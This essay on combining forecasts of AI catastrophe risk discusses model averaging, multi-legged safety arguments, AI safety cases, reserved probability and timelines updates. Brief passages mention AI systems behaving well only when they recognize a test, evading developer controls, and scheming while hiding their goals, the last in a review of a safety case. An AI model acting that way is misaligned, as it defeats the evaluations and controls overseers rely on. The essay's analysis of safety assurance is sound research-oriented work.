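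In the 2026 blog post with the 17.42% estimate, moving ten percentage points of weight between the chain's 42% and the superforecasters' 0.88% would change the result by about four points. When estimates are this far apart, publishing each one with its weight is more informative than publishing only the average, because readers can substitute their own weights.

### What every model leaves out

A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. So if every model assigns zero probability to the same route to catastrophe, the average does too, regardless of the weights or the number of models.

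*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases, each with a range that was supposed to contain the true number 95% of the time. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. The ensemble, which combined the individual models, was generally the most reliable forecast, but in November 2020 fewer than half of its ranges for the following week contained the true number. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, the number of cases was outside the ensemble's range for most places, even one week ahead.

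The models differed in structure, data and assumptions, but only 3 of the 26 assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. A model fitted to earlier weeks also doesn't account for a variant that appears later. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* similarly reports that most models struggled to predict cases in the autumn of 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly. Over the whole study, the ensemble did no better than a naive baseline at predicting cases three and four weeks ahead.

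Agreement between models is especially misleading in such periods. If 20 models omit the same factor, their forecasts may be close together even though all of them are wrong, and an analyst who measures uncertainty by the spread between them will then be too confident. The same could happen with AI risk if forecasters learn from one another which scenarios to consider.

Adding a model of a neglected route helps if someone has thought of the route. An analyst who has averaged five versions of Carlsmith's chain would learn more from a first model of gradual disempowerment than from a sixth version of the chain. For routes that nobody has thought of, the analyst can add only a catch-all, and cannot derive its weight or its prediction from the other models.

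## How much do independent lines of argument help?

Averaging several models produces a compromise between them. An analyst can instead support one conclusion with several arguments, each strong enough by itself, so the conclusion still holds if one is unsound. Safety engineers call these the legs of a multi-legged argument. How much a second leg helps depends on how likely it is to fail when the first one does.

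### Confidence in a system and in an argument

Engineers often describe a safety system, such as one that shuts down a reactor, by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. They also need to say how confident they are in that figure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. Engineers can then be 99% confident that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, but only if the tests resemble real use and the engineers notice every failure. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove doubt about either assumption.

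British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement for its protection software was a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 for the software. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning was roughly that if people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. They worked out when this reasoning is justified.

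Suppose an engineer is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the engineer is right, and the system always fails if the engineer is wrong. The overall probability of failure can then be as high as

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If y is 1 in 10,000 and the engineer wants to guarantee an overall risk of at most 1 in 1,000, x can be at most 0.0009. The engineer therefore needs at least 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. With 99% confidence, the bound is about 1 in 100, and making y smaller hardly changes it.

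This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the fallback probability set to 100%. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful by itself, but it improves quickly once the system is in use. If we are 99% confident that the failure probability is 1 in 2,000, the bound starts at about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,750, because even one success rules out a system that always fails. An estimate of the risk of human extinction can't improve in this way.

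### Adding a second leg

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several kinds of two-legged argument. Engineers might combine a proof that software meets its specification with statistical testing, or a complex argument with a deliberately simple one. They might also give the same evidence to two teams that don't talk to each other.

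Suppose each leg has a probability p of being unsound, and the correlation between their failures is r. The chance that both are unsound is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If two lines of argument each have a 10% chance of failing, both will fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 5.5% of the time when they have a correlation of 0.5.

| Chance that each leg is unsound | Both unsound, independent | Both unsound, correlation 0.1 | Both unsound, correlation 0.5 |
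|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Correlation matters most when the legs are strong. If two legs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, they leave a doubt of one in a million when they are independent, but about 1 in 2,000 when their correlation is 0.5. Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second leg has failed if the first has, which is p + r × (1 − p). This is never less than r, so a second leg with a correlation of 0.5 can at most halve the doubt. Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging models in the same way.

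People rarely know the correlation. Without it, they can only say that the chance of both legs failing is no higher than the smaller of the two separate chances. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses this limit for safety controls unless someone has shown that the controls are independent. If two legs each have a 10% chance of failure, the limit is 10%, so adding the second leg doesn't lower the estimate until someone shows that it would fail for different reasons.

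Mistakes in separate lines of argument are likely to be somewhat correlated. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that if engineers discovered that their tests did not resemble real use, they would also have reason to doubt that their specification was right, because either mistake suggests that they don't understand very well what the system needs to do.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also compare different kinds of second leg. In their example, adding a different kind of evidence helps much more than adding more of the same kind. A testing leg has a 10% chance of relying on a false assumption and leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true, so it gives 81% confidence. A second testing leg raises this to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions fail independently, or 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets are false. Adding a proof leg instead, also with a 10% chance of a false assumption,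 raises confidence from 81% to 98.1% if the assumptions fail independently, because a sound proof leaves no doubt of its own.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of combining testing with proof. The testing leg depends on an "oracle", which is whatever engineers use to decide whether the software passed each test. The proof leg depends on the specification.

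In one example, the oracle and the specification each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if they were independent. Successful testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt that the system is safe enough, and a successful proof alone leaves 12%. Both together leave 6.2%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 0.9%.

The benefit is much larger in another example, where each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt and the two together leave only 4.5%. The probabilities used in the example imply a 10% chance that the oracle and the specification are both wrong, compared with 17.5% if they were independent. Their mistakes are therefore negatively associated, although Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive. If it were positive and equally strong, their formula would leave a doubt of about 9%, so the large benefit depends on the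 two legs having different weaknesses.

A successful second leg can even reduce confidence. With one set of starting beliefs, successful testing gives 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%. The engineers in this example see only about a 1% chance that the software is perfect if the specification is right, so they expect the proof to fail. Littlewood and Wright also assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof is therefore much more likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.03% to almost 4%.

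Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that real experts may not hold such beliefs, and their cautious assumption about wrong specifications strengthens the effect. Still, when a system passes a check it was very likely to fail, it is sensible to examine the check. This applies to AI safety tests too, because a system that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

### Three arguments about black holes

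Giddings and Mangano's case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of legs that cover for one another. Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay very quickly.
2. If they don't decay, they probably can't get rid of their electric charge either. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival suggests that they are harmless.
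3. If they are both stable and neutral, the danger depends on the scale at which extra dimensions change gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime. Above that, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars much sooner than astronomers observe.

By the chain rule, the chance that all three parts fail is

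P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂ | ¬A₁) × P(¬A₃ | ¬A₁ and ¬A₂).

Suppose these are 1%, 20% and 5%. The chance that the whole argument fails is then 1 in 10,000. The 20% should be higher than the chance that the argument about charge fails by itself, because if black holes turned out not to decay, physicists would have misunderstood something important about them and might be wrong about their charge for the same reason. The last part relies on the ages of stars, which are a different kind of evidence, so that mistake is less likely to affect it.

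The last part also contains two arguments that cover different sizes of extra dimension, so neither backs up the other. If the calculation for small ones is wrong, the evidence from stars can't make up for the error. Ord and colleagues judged the combination significantly stronger than any one part, but not conclusive.

### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that they now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers, and criticizes the methods AI researchers use to write safety cases. A developer that mentions safety cases in its policy hasn't necessarily committed to stop if its case is weak.

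In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage of a model's life: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

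*Safety Cases* (2024) rated possible arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three, so developers have a reason to combine arguments.

Many parts of a safety case, however, are steps that must all be sound, rather than legs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment with seven such parts and finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 95%. The paper questions whether anyone could reach 99.3% for claims that depend on uncertain future events, and a full safety case would have many more parts.

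Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) respond in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the calculation should depend on how the parts support the conclusion. The table applies five of their formulas to parts with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the parts support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
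| All are necessary, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgments can therefore leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%. A reviewer who accepts every number still has to decide whether the developer combined them correctly.

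Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence, but their method can give too low a confidence. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. They then multiply by a 90% confidence that the two arguments are adequately diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication gives no credit to either argument if they are dependent. If dependence only meant that the second argument added nothing, the answer would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

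Other methods lower confidence too little when part of an argument is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an earlier critique by Graydon and Holloway, who found that all the methods they examined could give implausible results. In one method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula would put confidence in the system's safety at 0.009%, and they would reject such an argument before calculating anything.

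### Recording objections

Developers can also keep a list of defeaters, the specific objections that would undermine a case. The safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a target of 1 in 10,000. One open objection on its list is that nobody has derived that number or assessed confidence in it.

The two main arguments in that case are that the AI system lacks the ability to cause the harm and that the company's controls would stop it if it tried. Many of the objections would defeat a case that relied on inability alone, but they are less serious here because the controls could still prevent the harm. Both arguments could fail together, however, because a system that proved more capable than its developers thought might also be better at evading their controls.

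A long list of answered objections can be misleading if the objections were weak. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about this and recommends recording the reason for each objection, its assumptions and how serious it is. If a developer dismisses an objection, the reason for the dismissal should also be recorded so that a later reviewer can check it.

Outsiders may find objections that a developer has missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that a model cannot scheme, which would involve pursuing its own goals while hiding them from its developers. The reviewers read the argument separately before comparing concerns, which makes them less likely to repeat one another's mistakes. They then checked its logic and developed their three most promising counter-cases.

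### Can reviewers judge confidence reliably?

There is little evidence that they can. At Sizewell B, later testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure that regulators had accepted, but one success is weak evidence of how often such judgments are right. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed practitioners and found that review and defeaters were among their most common methods for gaining confidence. This doesn't show whether their confidence is justified. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, some participants also doubted that anyone could reduce a detailed assessment to a number.

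*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may have to search through documents to find the argument, and that developers tend to assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. It proposes using language models as reviewers, which could make review cheaper, although the models' errors may be correlated.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares a reviewer to a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong 1 time in 20, people can reasonably put 95% confidence in the next one. Measuring a reviewer's reliability in the same way would require a long record of similar safety cases and their outcomes. By the formula in *R-BED*, 29 correct judgments in a row would support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1 in 10. Supporting an error rate below 1 in 1,000, roughly what the conservative bound required, would take 2,995 in a row.

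## How much probability should be kept outside the chain of steps?

Reserved probability is the part of an estimate that a forecaster sets aside for routes to the outcome that the chain of steps leaves out, and for the chance that the argument is unsound. The methods for calculating it address different doubts, and applied to Carlsmith's 5% they can give results from about 4% to more than 30%.

### A term for other routes

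Suppose the chain is sound but incomplete. Let c be the probability that all its steps happen, and r the probability of a catastrophe by some other route if they don't. Then

P(X) = c + (1 − c) × r.

If c and r are both 5%, the total is 5% + 95% × 5%, or about 10%. The factor 1 − c prevents double counting, because the first term already covers every future in which all the steps happen.

Choosing r is the hard part. People who have given one figure for a single route and another for a wider total have chosen a value without stating it, and rearranging the formula recovers it:

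r = (total − c) / (1 − c).

| Who | Single route | Wider total | Implied r | Total if applied to Carlsmith's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5% | 6–7% | 1–2% | 6–7% |
| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | 7–14% | 12–19% |
| Adelstein | 2.6% | 10.6% | 8% | 13% |
| Christiano | 22% | 46% | 31% | 34% |

Carlsmith's value is the lowest partly because his wider total adds only other ways for AI to seek power. He also writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. The others also counted misuse or war, and Christiano included failures that he would not blame on AI. An r of 5% is therefore probably low for someone who wants to cover every route to catastrophe.

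### Mixing in a fallback probability

The first formula can only raise an estimate, and it assumes that the chain's own number is right. If the whole argument might be unsound, the forecaster needs the total-probability formula again. Let f be the chance that the argument fails and b the fallback probability:

P(X) = (1 − f) × c + f × b.

This moves the estimate toward the fallback from whichever side it started on. The table shows the effect on Carlsmith's 5%.

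| Chance that the argument fails | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6% | 5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

Suppose someone is 95% sure of catastrophe. With a 20% chance that the argument fails and a fallback estimate of 30%, the probability of catastrophe drops to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, or 82%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe more than triples, from 5% to 18%. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate for the same reason that it raises an extremely low one.

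The 2026 blog post with the 17.42% estimate is a mixture of this kind, with a superforecaster median as its fallback.

Both probabilities in the mixture have to be for the same event. It would be a mistake to mix Carlsmith's 5%, which covers one route, with a fallback that covers every kind of AI catastrophe. A forecaster who wants the total should add the other routes to the chain first:

P(X) = (1 − f) × [c + (1 − c) × r] + f × b.

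### Giving a range

Sometimes a forecaster thinks that a model may be wrong but has no idea how, and so has no basis for choosing b. The fallback must still lie between 0% and 100%, so the estimate must lie between

(1 − f) × c and (1 − f) × c + f.

With a 10% chance that the model is wrong, Carlsmith's 5% becomes a range from 4.5% to 14.5%. The range contains every answer the forecaster could reach by picking a fallback probability for the case where the model is wrong, including some very implausible ones, so it is not a confidence interval. Its width always equals the chance that the model is wrong. A 30% chance of error gives 3.5% to 33.5%, which is too wide for most purposes.

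A narrow range can be enough to make a decision without choosing a fallback. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%. With f at 10%, the fallback would have to be above 55% to justify the precaution, since (10% − 4.5%) / 10% = 55%. Many people who could not name a fallback would be confident that it was below 55%.

### Estimating without the chain

The forecaster can also estimate the total risk directly, preferably before seeing the product of the steps. If this estimate covers all routes, it should be higher than the chain's. For example, a direct estimate of 15% and a chain estimate of 5% imply an r of 10.5%. The two estimates are consistent if the forecaster can point to coups, wars and other routes outside the chain that add up to about ten percentage points.

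If those routes seem to add only four points, the chain-based total is 9%, so that total or the 15% is wrong. Multiplying only part of the chain can help locate the problem. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* does this with the superforecasters' medians, which imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage but only 0.5% for full disempowerment. Someone who had directly guessed 10% for the damage and 4% for disempowerment would know to look at the step between them.

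When the two figures still disagree after this, the forecaster can take a weighted average,

P(X) = w × (chain-based estimate) + (1 − w) × (direct estimate),

which with equal weights gives 12% here. Averaging too early would hide the disagreement before anyone had learned from it.

### Choosing the fallback

The best fallback is a base rate, if there is one. Alexander used 50% as the fallback in his election model example, but a footnote to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. With his 1% chance of a flawed model, the choice barely matters, since the incumbent's chance of winning is 99.5% with the 50% fallback and 99.9% with the 90% one. If the chance of a flaw were 20%, the results would be 90% and 98%.

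AI catastrophe has no useful base rate, so the next best option is a broad expert estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Its own ensemble of four language models gave 6% and 12.3%. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the fallback also varies widely with the choice of model. Linear interpolation gives about 3% by 2070 for the experts and 8.5% for the ensemble. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of failing, using these figures as fallbacks changes his 5% estimate to 4.6% and 5.7%, respectively.

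A catastrophe in these forecasts means the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, or could lose control of its future without one, so the figures are only a rough substitute. Some experts' estimates also rely on the argument in question. If that argument is unsound, their estimates are wrong too, and the fallback should be the estimates they would have given without it.

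Forecasters who don't know the argument well can therefore help set the fallback, which is supposed to describe what sensible people would think if the argument carried no weight. A participant in an earlier tournament on existential risk commented under Carlsmith's post that most superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. That is a good reason not to treat their low estimates as a refutation, but those estimates may be close to what the fallback should be.

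Alexander's rule of returning to one's earlier belief is hard to apply here, because people who have thought about AI risk for years can't easily remember what they believed before. One solution is to consider separately the different ways Carlsmith's general picture could be wrong. Suppose that, if it is wrong, there is a 75% chance that AI systems are safer than he thinks and a 25% chance that they are dangerous in ways he didn't consider. If the total risk from AI is 4% in the first case and 20% in the second, the fallback estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%. The inputs are still guesses, but others can dispute each one separately.

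Even the lottery, Alexander's example of a probability that stays tiny despite doubt about the model, needs this kind of care. He imagines a commissioner who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning and is more likely than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

An error in the fallback has a limited effect on a moderate estimate, unlike a tiny one. Changing b by ten percentage points changes the result by only f × 10 points, or two points if f is 20%. Changing r by ten points changes the result by 9.5 points if c is 5% and the chain is assumed sound. Further work on Carlsmith's 5% should therefore probably focus on the missing routes.

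### Counting the same doubt twice

Carlsmith's 5% already allows for some of his outside doubts, so a full correction would count those twice. The arithmetic for avoiding this is simple if we know how much doubt the estimate already includes. Let g be the chance of failure that the author has allowed for, and f the chance that the reader thinks is right. The reader should then give the fallback a weight of only

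(f − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose that Carlsmith's 5% estimate had already allowed for a 20% chance that the argument fails, and the reader prefers 30%. The estimate then has 80% of its weight on the argument, and the reader wants 70%. The correction therefore gives the fallback a weight of 10% / 80%, or 12.5%, and keeps 87.5% on the estimate, since 87.5% of 80% is 70%. If Carlsmith and the reader both use a fallback of 15%, the corrected estimate is 6.3%. Applying the full 30% would have given 8%.

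Nobody else knows the value of g for Carlsmith's 5% estimate, and Carlsmith probably doesn't either. His response to the superforecasters shows how hard it is to separate such doubts. He had expected many thoughtful people to put the risk lower than he did, and had already partly allowed for their disagreement. When the superforecasters estimated 1%, he became only somewhat less confident in his own view. He reasoned that he had to lower his confidence a little, because higher estimates from them would have raised it. A reader who now averages his estimate with theirs repeats part of that adjustment.

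The clean solution is to have the forecaster first estimate the probability of each step as if the general picture were right, and only then estimate how likely the picture is to be wrong. People will not do this perfectly, but it is easier than trying to remove an unknown allowance for a wrong picture from the step estimates afterward.

Double counting is less of a worry for routes that the chain leaves out. Premise 4 of Carlsmith's six is false in a future where people use obedient AI to stage a coup, so adjusting the probabilities of his premises could not have accounted for that risk.

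### Is the reserve arbitrary?

Carlsmith called his extra percentage point or two "especially unprincipled", and a critic could say the same of any value of r. Defenders of the term usually answer, correctly, that leaving it out is also a choice, since that sets r to exactly zero. But this doesn't support any particular positive number.

Experience also justifies the critic's concern. Someone who can pick a correction after seeing the product can reach almost any answer, and most of the rise in the blogger's estimate to 17.42% came from changing the general corrections rather than reconsidering the steps.

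Forecasters can reduce the problem by writing down r, f and b before multiplying the steps, and by publishing them separately from the chain so that readers can replace them. The routes outside the chain that people have already described also set a minimum for r. For example, a forecaster who believes there is a 3% chance of a catastrophic coup outside the chain cannot consistently set r at 1%.

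### Learning about what isn't on the list

A catch-all doesn't predict anything, so Bayes' theorem can't say exactly how evidence should change its probability. But it can give an upper limit. If the model gave the evidence E a probability of P(E | A), the chance that the model is wrong can rise to at most

f / [f + (1 − f) × P(E | A)],

which is the answer if E was certain to appear given a wrong model. Suppose that f was 10%. After an event to which the model gave a 50% chance, f can be at most 18%. After an event to which it gave 5%, f could be as high as 69%. So a forecaster can tell from the model alone whether a surprise is big enough to justify abandoning it.

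When a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest looking for such evidence before a catastrophe by comparing those predictions with how often the disasters happen. Carlsmith expects a good number of early accidents before AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage. If AI caused major damage without those accidents, that would count against his picture of how the danger develops, even though the damage is one of his steps.

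Evidence of this sort says little about routes that produce no early signs. For those the forecaster has to keep relying on judgment.

### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if you refuse. If you give the threat a one in a trillion chance of being real and the stranger names 10²⁰ victims, refusing still leads to 100 million expected deaths. The stranger can always name a larger number, so an improbable but huge loss determines every choice. Alexander wrote his essay after an online discussion of this puzzle turned into an argument about the Large Hadron Collider.

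Reserving probability for the chance that an argument is wrong seems to make people more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims magic powers and threatens vast harm unless he is given money. If any argument may be flawed, including the argument that strangers don't have magic powers, then perhaps no threat should get a probability below, say, one in a million.

But a minimum like that is impossible. If only one of ten million threats can be true, giving each a probability of one in a million would make the total 1,000%. Most of them must therefore be much less likely than that, however fallible the person judging them. Ord and colleagues accept that people can be right about such small probabilities, and cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. The chance that an argument is flawed also has to be multiplied by the probability that the threat is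 real if the argument is flawed, which is minuscule for threats involving magic powers.

The more general reply is that reserved probability matters to a decision only where it differs between the options. The expected loss that someone avoids by acting is

[P(X | not acting) − P(X | acting)] × size of the loss.

If an unknown disaster is equally likely either way, the bracket is zero, so the size of the loss is irrelevant. Ord and colleagues dealt with the dropped pencil this way. The same reasoning works for the mugger if you think handing over the wallet is as likely to cause a magical disaster as keeping it.

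The reply works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. With 10²⁰ victims, a difference of one in 10¹⁵ amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely. To escape the mugger entirely, people have to limit how much a loss can count or ignore probabilities below some threshold, and either rule can lead to strange choices elsewhere. But any theory that multiplies tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes has this difficulty. It has little to do with whether Carlsmith's 5% should be 10%, since most people would take precautions against either risk even without astronomical numbers of victims.

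### When the reserve changes a decision

We can use the same principle to see which practical choices depend on the reserve. Suppose a government can afford only one of two precautions. Better tests for power-seeking would halve c, the probability of Carlsmith's chain, but leave r, the probability reserved for other routes, unchanged. Slowing the development of AI would cut both c and r by a third. In the table, c and r are both 5%, and the effects of the precautions are invented.

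| | Risk from the chain alone | Risk including other routes |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 5% | 9.75% |
| Better tests | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Slower development | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The tests are the better choice if we consider only the chain, but slower development is better once we include the other routes. Leaving out the probability reserved for those routes would favour precautions against the one danger that somebody had modelled in detail.

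If the government were instead choosing between two kinds of test, neither of which affected other routes, the reserve would hardly matter. Even a large reserve would add almost the same amount to both options.

### A procedure

The steps below apply the methods in sequence to the 5%. All the other numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the 5% includes no allowance for the estimate being built on the wrong structure.

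1. Define the event and the deadline. Here it is an existential catastrophe caused by AI, by any route, before 2070.
2. Estimate its probability directly and write it down. Say 12%.
3. Write down r, f and b, with reasons. Say 5%, 20% and 8%.
4. Work through the chain as if its general picture were right, which gives 5%.
5. Add the other routes: 5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%.
6. Mix in the fallback: 0.8 × 9.75% + 0.2 × 8% = 9.4%.
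7. Repeat the last step with the lowest and highest fallbacks that seem reasonable. Values of 1% and 30% give 8% and 13.8%.
8. Compare the result with the direct estimate. To reach 12%, r would have to be about 8.4% instead of 5%, so the forecaster should reconsider both numbers.
9. Check whether any available choice would change within the range, and publish the separate parts along with the total.

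If step 9 shows that no choice would change, there is no need to argue about the fallback any further.

### Forecasters who publish their adjustments

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, reports its models' predictions separately from its forecasters' beliefs. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it calls the second kind "all-things-considered forecasts", which it defines as including adjustments to the models' output. These forecasts are mostly about dates, not catastrophes, but they show what happens to probability kept outside the chain of steps when new evidence arrives.

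The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median was late 2030. He set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland had made a similar allowance before. The group's April 2025 model had given December 2028 for a slightly different milestone, and he had said 2030. By December 2025 he was glad he had made the allowance, because the group had found that the old model contained a bug and didn't properly account for diminishing returns to research. The new model's central date was three to five years later than the old one's. He thought the new model needed a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes because the group had tested it more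 thoroughly.

Some of his adjustments also pointed toward faster progress. He raised from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of automated coding, partly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo, using the same model with his own inputs, did not change his median but moved some probability to both earlier and later dates. He kept a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050.

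In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) added two more methods for predicting when coding will be automated. One used how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other used AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the researchers found somewhat encouraging.

Less than three months later, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. By the formula for surprises, someone who had put the chance of a wrong model at 10% could now raise it to as much as 74%.

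The forecasters now all expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone comes after automated coding. If they are right, Lifland's December 2025 allowance for unknown mistakes moved his median in the wrong direction, although the similar allowance he made earlier that year had seemed wise at the time. His range was slightly better, because its 10th percentile was mid-2027. Unknown mistakes have no reliable direction, which favours Kokotajlo's approach of widening the forecast on both sides unless there is a specific reason to shift it.

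Lifland and colleagues got new dates by keeping the old model and discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027, earlier than any of their simple extrapolations. But this method can only select among futures that the model's structure already allows. The team also looked for reasons the model had been wrong, but came to no strong conclusions.

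Toby Ord, first author of *Probing the Improbable*, avoids relying on a single model. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. A range that wide needs no extra probability set aside in case the model is wrong. It still affects decisions, because it favours dividing effort between work that could produce results within three years and work that takes decades.
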